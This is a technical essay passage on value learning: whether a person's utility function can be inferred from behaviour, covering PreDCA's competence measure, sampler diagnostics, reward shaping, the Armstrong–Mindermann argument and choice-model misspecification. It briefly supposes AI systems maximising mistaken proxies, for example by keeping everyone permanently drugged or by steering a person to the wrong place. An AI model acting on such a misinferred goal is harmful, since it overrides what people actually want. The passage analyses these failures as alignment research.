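One objection to PreDCA is that it would rank a useless utility function highest. This function gives one point for behaving exactly as a particular person's brain would and zero for anything else. It would rank highest because the person maximizes it perfectly and almost no random policy does.

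If a program simply lists the person's actions, adding more actions does not change the candidate's weight. Naming one of *N* possible actions takes log₂ *N* bits, and matching it raises *g* by the same amount. In a quick version of the argument, each action counts as only one symbol of program length but divides the probability of a random match by *N*, so the weight wrongly appears to grow without limit.

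The objection does hold if the program generates the actions instead of listing them. A brain has a finite description, so the program's length stops growing while *g* keeps rising with each decision. Suppose a simple robot runs a 500-bit program and chooses among four actions at each decision. A sensible utility function that takes 50 bits makes two of the four acceptable, and the robot always picks one of those two. If random policies choose every action with equal probability, each decision adds 2 bits to *g* under exact imitation and 1 bit under the sensible candidate.

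| Decisions | Score of exact imitation (*g* − *K*) | Score of the sensible candidate (*g* − *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 − 500 = −300 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| 450 | 900 − 500 = 400 | 450 − 50 = 400 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 − 50 = 950 |

Exact imitation is favored after 450 decisions. A human brain has a far longer description, but a policy also specifies what the person would do in situations that never arose. With one yes-or-no observation per step, 50 steps already allow about 10^15 possible histories.

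The reply is to use a simplicity prior over policies too. A random policy is then the behaviour of a random program, and the robot's own 500-bit program has a probability of about 2^−500, so no utility function can give the robot a *g* much above 500. A utility function that rewards exact imitation of the robot also has a *K* of about 500, so it scores at most about zero. If the sensible candidate has *K* = 50 and *g* = 120, it scores much higher, at 70. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reaches the same conclusion for its newer measure of agency, under which a utility function that only rewards the observed policy typically scores about zero.

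This seems to be a good answer to the objection, but it makes the denominator much harder to estimate. Multilevel splitting relies on random changes that preserve most of a policy's utility. Changing one action in a long list usually does this, but changing one symbol in a program often doesn't, which is also why random walks over utility programs stall. The estimate of 90,000 draws therefore applies to the version of the formula that overfits, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for the repaired version.

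The repair also makes it easy for random programs to be competent. A short program can plan by brute force, given enough time. It needs a description of *U*, a description of the world and a few lines of search code, and in a finite problem it does at least as well as any person. The score *g* − *K* therefore can't exceed the length of the world's description by more than a constant, however capable the person is. Limiting the random programs' running time would exclude most such planners. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that its measure will eventually need priors designed for limited computing resources.

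A simplicity prior over policies doesn't help against simple proxies for what someone wants. Suppose one utility function rewards certain chemical states associated with happiness, and another rewards the kind of life people would want if they understood the alternatives better. An ordinary person's behaviour may serve both about equally well. If the first takes 200 bits to specify and the second takes 260, the first is favoured by 2^60 to 1, and an AI that maximised it might keep everyone permanently drugged. Better sampling would only find the first function more reliably.

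Armstrong and Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone can't determine a utility function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, however, conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent with known beliefs determines the agent's utility function, apart from differences that don't affect its preferences locally. A later note in the document says the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true.

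## Checking the result, and what sampling cannot settle

A sampled posterior can be wrong because the sampling went badly. Standard checks test for this, and more computing time or a better algorithm can usually fix it. Other errors would remain even with perfect samples, because the person's behaviour may fit more than one utility function, or the choice model may misdescribe how the person chooses.

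### Checks on the computation

The most common check, R-hat, compares several Markov chains that started in different places. If *W* is the average variance within a chain and *V* is the variance of the chains' averages, then for long chains

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{V}{W}}.$$

Chains that have each covered the whole posterior have nearly equal averages, so R-hat is close to 1. A common rule is to distrust results with an R-hat above 1.01.

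In the earlier example of a person who strongly prefers either tea or coffee, the posterior has equal peaks at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If two of four chains settle at each peak, *V* is 1.33, *W* is 0.01 and R-hat is 11.6, a clear warning. If all four settle at the same peak, R-hat is about 1.00 even though the chains have missed half the distribution. When each chain is equally likely to end at either peak, all four settle at the same one one time in eight. When 90% of starting points lead to the same peak, this happens 66% of the time, and even ten chains would miss the other peak 35% of the time.

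Another check is the effective sample size, which for a chain of *N* steps is

$$\frac{N}{1+2\sum_k\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples *k* steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 10,000 steps are worth about 526 independent samples. The typical error of an estimate is then more than four times as large as with 10,000 independent samples. But the correlations come from the same chain, so a chain that moves freely around one peak and never finds the other gets a good score.

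Simulation-based calibration can detect this. The programmer draws a utility function from the prior, simulates a person's choices under it, runs the sampler on those choices, and records where the true value ranks among the sampled ones. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler produces every rank equally often, because the true value is one more draw from the posterior. With 99 samples per run, the true value should fall outside all of them 2% of the time. It would fall outside about 22% of the time if the sampler's standard deviations were half as large as they should be, and about half the time if the sampler covered only one peak of the two-peaked posterior.

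This check requires hundreds of complete runs, so it is slow if each run takes hours. A sampler that ignores the choices and returns the prior also passes, so good coverage in gridworlds was only weak evidence for QVIRL. Ranking the candidates by how well they explain the simulated choices exposes that failure, since the true utility function would usually rank higher than random draws from the prior.

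The best way to find programming mistakes is to compare the sampler's results with exact enumeration. For the person who picked tea twice, the exact posterior for "likes tea" is 0.62, and an estimate from 10,000 independent samples should match it to within about 0.005. A program that accidentally counted only one of the two choices would return 0.49. But a small case may lack the feature that makes the sampler fail. In the café and cake tray example, a chain crosses easily between the peaks with one day of data and passes the test, but with 20 days of data it would almost never cross.

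A posterior predictive check tests the model instead of the sampler. It draws candidate utility functions from the posterior, simulates new choices under each, and compares them with the real record. Suppose someone drinks tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends for two weeks. A model with one fixed taste reproduces the total of ten teas and four coffees quite well. But among simulated fortnights with exactly four coffees, only one in 1,001 has all four at the weekend. The check reveals this mismatch only if someone compares weekdays with weekends, and it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices.

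### Different rewards, same behaviour

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing behaviour. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero wherever the episode ends, and sets

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. That term is the same whatever the person does, so it can't affect their choices.

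The corridor with a kitchen, hall, street and café shows how much shaping can change the apparent motive. The tea's reward counts at the step that reaches the kitchen, where discounting makes it worth 0.9. The shaping uses Φ = 0.9 in the hall and 0.81 in the street.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hall to street | 0 | −0.171 |
| Street to hall | 0 | 0 |
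| Street to café | 0 | −0.81 |

The first reward function describes someone who loves tea, and the second describes someone who gets nothing from tea, dislikes the street and hates the café. Under both functions, stepping left is better by 0.171 in the hall and by 0.81 in the street. A Boltzmann chooser therefore behaves identically in either case, so if the two functions have equal priors, their posteriors stay equal however many choices we observe.

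The ambiguity is harmless for an agent choosing only steps in this corridor, because the same steps are best under both functions. It matters if the agent adds a front door to the hall. If leaving has a reward of 0 under both functions, the tea-lover still wants to go to the kitchen, while the other person doesn't care which way they leave.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of the problem for a close relative of Boltzmann choice, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ. Given a policy π that takes every action with some probability, one can pick any value *v*(*s*) for each state, and exactly one reward function fits both:

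$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

An MDP with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4,000 rewards, one for each action in each state. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 3,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that ordinary Boltzmann choice leaves the same freedom, and a further one if rewards may depend on where an action leads. Suppose someone takes a bus that goes to the park or the library with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two destinations explain the ride as well as 0 and 10, or 1,000 and −990, because only the average affects the choice, and each pair averages 5. If an agent could make the bus always go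 to the park, the inferred reward for the ride might be 10, 0 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, reward functions that fit the earlier behaviour can give that action any average reward.

Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can be more informative than demonstrations. If people's choices between stretches have Boltzmann noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Noiseless comparisons determine less because they show only which stretch is better, while the frequency of mistakes in noisy comparisons also shows how much better it is. This advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

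### What a second environment adds

Changing the discount rate makes it possible to tell the tea-lover from the person who hates the café. Lowering the rate from 0.9 to 0.5 makes turning back from the street to get tea worth much less, so the tea-lover in the hall now steps left 66% of the time (with β = 1). The person who hates the café still steps left 54% of the time, because they were never walking towards a delayed reward.

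Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people share a reward function but have different discount rates, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same function.

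The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may magnify small errors. In the corridor, at a discount rate of 0.5, it would take about 70 observed steps from the hall to separate the two explanations by two standard errors. At a rate of 0.89, the predicted probabilities differ by only 0.004, so it would take about 60,000.

It is also hard to find two people who differ only in how heavily they discount the future, since they probably differ in other tastes too. Watching the same person in several places is more realistic, but it requires that their reward function stay the same and that the observer know how each place works.

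The remaining constant doesn't affect behaviour in a process that never ends. It would matter if the agent could end the process, because adding a point per step makes continuing more rewarding. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds a similar limit in a different setting. When a change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update on new evidence, the change shows which options became more attractive relative to others in the same context, but not the absolute level of reward.

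### Why a simplicity prior does not settle it

The results so far take the choice model as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer has to infer it too. Their argument has seven steps:

1. A person's policy comes from a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases.
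2. Suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing.
3. Every reward function fits this policy with some planner, such as one that ignores rewards and always outputs the policy. The observer therefore needs a prior over pairs (*p*, *R*), and the natural candidate is a simplicity prior.
4. Any program for a pair that fits is almost a program for the policy, since it only has to run *p* on *R*. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
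5. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. One is the planner that ignores rewards, together with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. These are therefore among the simplest pairs.
6. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair gives an anti-rational planner and the reward function −*R*. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.
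7. A sensible pair also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

The first six steps are close to proofs, provided the programming language can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the seventh only as a conjecture. Their main evidence is that describing bias takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to reproduce such differences.

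The next table uses invented program lengths to show how a simplicity prior would apply to a smoker who wants to quit.

| Planner and reward function | Length in bits | Weight relative to the sensible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat impulsive, values health | 1,060 | 1 |
| Reversed planner, values illness | 1,065 | 1/32 |
| Ignores rewards, values nothing | 1,010 | 2^50 |
| Grabs immediate reward, values doing whatever the policy does | 1,015 | 2^45 |

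For an agent that maximises average utility, the last of these degenerate pairs is the most harmful, because the agent would try to keep the smoker behaving exactly as they do now. The zero reward function adds nothing to any option, so its enormous weight doesn't affect the agent's choice. The reversed pair cancels only 1/32 of the sensible pair's contribution to the average.

Observing behavior in more environments doesn't help, since the policy in step 2 already covers all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if we count running time as well as program length, or if we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. A language designed to give the sensible pair a short name would solve the problem, but its designer would already have to know which pair is sensible.

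### Adding the missing assumption

One way to address this is to assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The competence measure *g* from *Finding Goals in the World Model* is based on this assumption. For the person who had tea on four mornings out of five, *g* is 2.4 bits for "wants tea" but only 0.05 for "wants coffee", since 31 of the 32 possible sequences contain at least as much coffee as the observed one. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value scores zero. Boltzmann choice with a positive β relies on a similar assumption, since it never makes the worse option more likely than the better one.

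Assuming that people are competent removes the reversed and empty candidates, and a simplicity prior over policies handles the candidate that rewards imitation. But the competence assumption is wrong wherever someone fails systematically. For example, it can treat daily smoking as evidence that a person wants to smoke, even if they want to quit.

Another way is to learn the planner by observing the person on tasks where the reward is known, and use it to infer the unknown rewards. An anti-rational planner would predict that someone trying to win at chess gives away their queen, so a few games would rule it out. Shah and other colleagues tested learned planners in 2019, separately from their vase study. An early version of this work started from a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann call that version promising. Skalse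 and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the finished study found significant practical difficulties.

Anchoring on known rewards fixes the sign of the reward function, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes where the rewards are known as where they are being inferred. Someone who thinks six moves ahead at chess may still be impulsive about cigarettes. The method also assumes that the observer is right about the known rewards. An observer who assumes that chess players want to win would be wrong about a parent who is trying to lose to a small child.

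Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. They point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree on these judgments, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A system could, for example, treat sincere regret as evidence of a mistake.

It could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe he will win because he seems confident. She makes the same decision through a different calculation in each case. Telling the calculations apart by examining her brain would require knowing what each part of the calculation represents, which is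 also a hard problem.

People's judgements about rationality also vary between cultures, and sometimes in the same person from one day to the next, so somebody has to choose a normative assumption and defend it. Every method covered so far already makes such an assumption in its choice model, and an error in that assumption carries directly into the posterior.

### A habit mistaken for a preference

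As data accumulate, a posterior usually concentrates on the candidate utility function whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the person's actual ones, measured by the KL divergence of the actual probabilities from the predicted ones. This candidate predicts the same choices as the true utility function if the choice model is right. Under a wrong choice model, it may be far from the true utility function, and further data make the system more certain of it.

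Suppose someone likes tea (utility 1 for tea, 0 for coffee) but works beside a coffee machine. On 70% of mornings they take a coffee without thinking. On the others they make a Boltzmann choice with β = 1, so they have tea on 22% of mornings overall. The observer's model leaves out the habit. The divergence from the person's actual choice frequencies to the model's predictions is 0.007 nats per morning for "likes coffee", 0.17 for "indifferent" and 0.57 for "likes tea". The table shows the posterior after typical records.

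| Record and choice model | Likes tea | Likes coffee | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teas and 8 coffees, no habit in the model | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 11 teas and 39 coffees, no habit in the model | 7 × 10^−13 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 11 teas and 39 coffees, correct habit in the model | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The second row would pass every check. With three candidates, the program can compute the posterior exactly, so there is no sampling error. The row also passes a posterior predictive check on the number of teas, since "likes coffee" predicts about 13 teas in 50 mornings, give or take 3, and the person had 11.

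Watching the person somewhere else would expose the mistake. Away from the machine, they choose tea 73% of the time. A system that added the new mornings to the old ones would need about 60 new mornings before "likes tea" became as probable as "likes coffee". Comparing the two places would show much sooner that no fixed taste explains the choices in both.

Adding a habit of unknown strength to the model corrects the error but creates an ambiguity, because a tea-lover who drinks coffee by habit on 63% of mornings behaves exactly like a coffee-lover with no habit. A more flexible choice model is less likely to rule out the true explanation, but it allows more explanations that fit the data equally well.

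Some statisticians weaken the likelihood when they distrust a model. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 would reduce the odds favouring coffee over tea in the second row from about 10^12 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The system would still favour the wrong drink, but it would have more reason to ask.

### How much error each choice model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. The answer depends on the choice model and on what the reward function is for.

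| Assumed choice model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely ones and every action is possible | A wrong β only |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

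So if the system only needs to know which option is best, a Boltzmann choice model can often identify it even when people don't choose exactly as the model assumes. The model fails for the coffee habit because the person's most frequent action isn't the one they prefer.

The tolerance for a wrong β holds only in the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, β determines how strongly the system updates on each choice, and in QVIRL's gridworld tests, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

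None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in either can cause a large error in the result. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions after removing shaping and differences of scale, so that 0 means they rank policies the same way and 1 is the maximum. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two functions.

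In the corridor example, suppose the true discount rate is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Adding 1,000 times the earlier shaping, calculated at 0.89, leaves the observer's predictions unchanged, so the inferred reward function may include it. If an agent then plans with that function at the true rate, the shaping no longer cancels. It leaves a penalty of 9 points for each step into the hall and 8.1 for each step into the street. These penalties are far larger than the tea is worth, so from the street the agent would send the tea-lover to the café.

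Skalse and Abate also prove that no choice model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward is robust to small errors in the observed policy, partly because their measure of distance between reward functions ignores the strength of preferences. A person who values tea 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.02% of the time, compared with 49.98% for a person with the opposite preference. Their policies are almost identical even though their rankings are opposite, but confusing the two people would do little harm.

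These are worst cases, and a prior can make them improbable. Few sensible priors would give much weight to a reward function with shaping terms in the hundreds. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of the failures, as long as the restricted set still contains the true one. Elsewhere, they report milder experimental results from Chan and colleagues, who tried many choice models from behavioural psychology in 2021. Wrong models could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Improving a choice model is therefore worthwhile, though an almost correct model does not guarantee an accurate inferred reward.

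### People without a utility function

All of this assumes that the person has a utility function for the system to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, arguing that people often can't rank options that serve different values and construct many of their preferences when a decision comes up.

Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a teacher and becoming a musician. If the two careers had equal utility, an extra £500 a year for teaching would make them choose teaching. Most people in this position would still be undecided, so no utility function describes them. A posterior split evenly between "prefers teaching" and "prefers music" misrepresents them too, because it implies that they have a preference the system hasn't yet discovered. The system would keep asking, and the answers might depend on how it asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order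 of questions can change how people assess their own values.

A modest repair is to keep the same sampling algorithms but change how the system uses the samples. The system treats one option as better than another only if nearly all the sampled utility functions rank it higher, and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. It would act on its own less often, and it still couldn't determine whether a disagreement among the functions is permanent or would disappear with more evidence.

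The stronger reply is that a utility function can usefully summarize someone's choices in a limited domain without being a fact about their mind. Twenty weights may predict very well which flats a person will like, and the system can test those predictions on choices it hasn't seen, on different days and with differently worded questions. This doesn't require the person to have a utility function over whole lives.

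This seems right for a tool that ranks flats, but it does not support ambitious value learning, which needs a utility function that holds everywhere. Even the tool can end up scoring flats outside the range its data covers, without warning, because searching for the highest score tends to turn up unusual options. If nobody in the data considered a flat far from their family, distance from family may not be among the 20 features, and the best-scoring flat may be a bright, cheap one three hours from the person's family.
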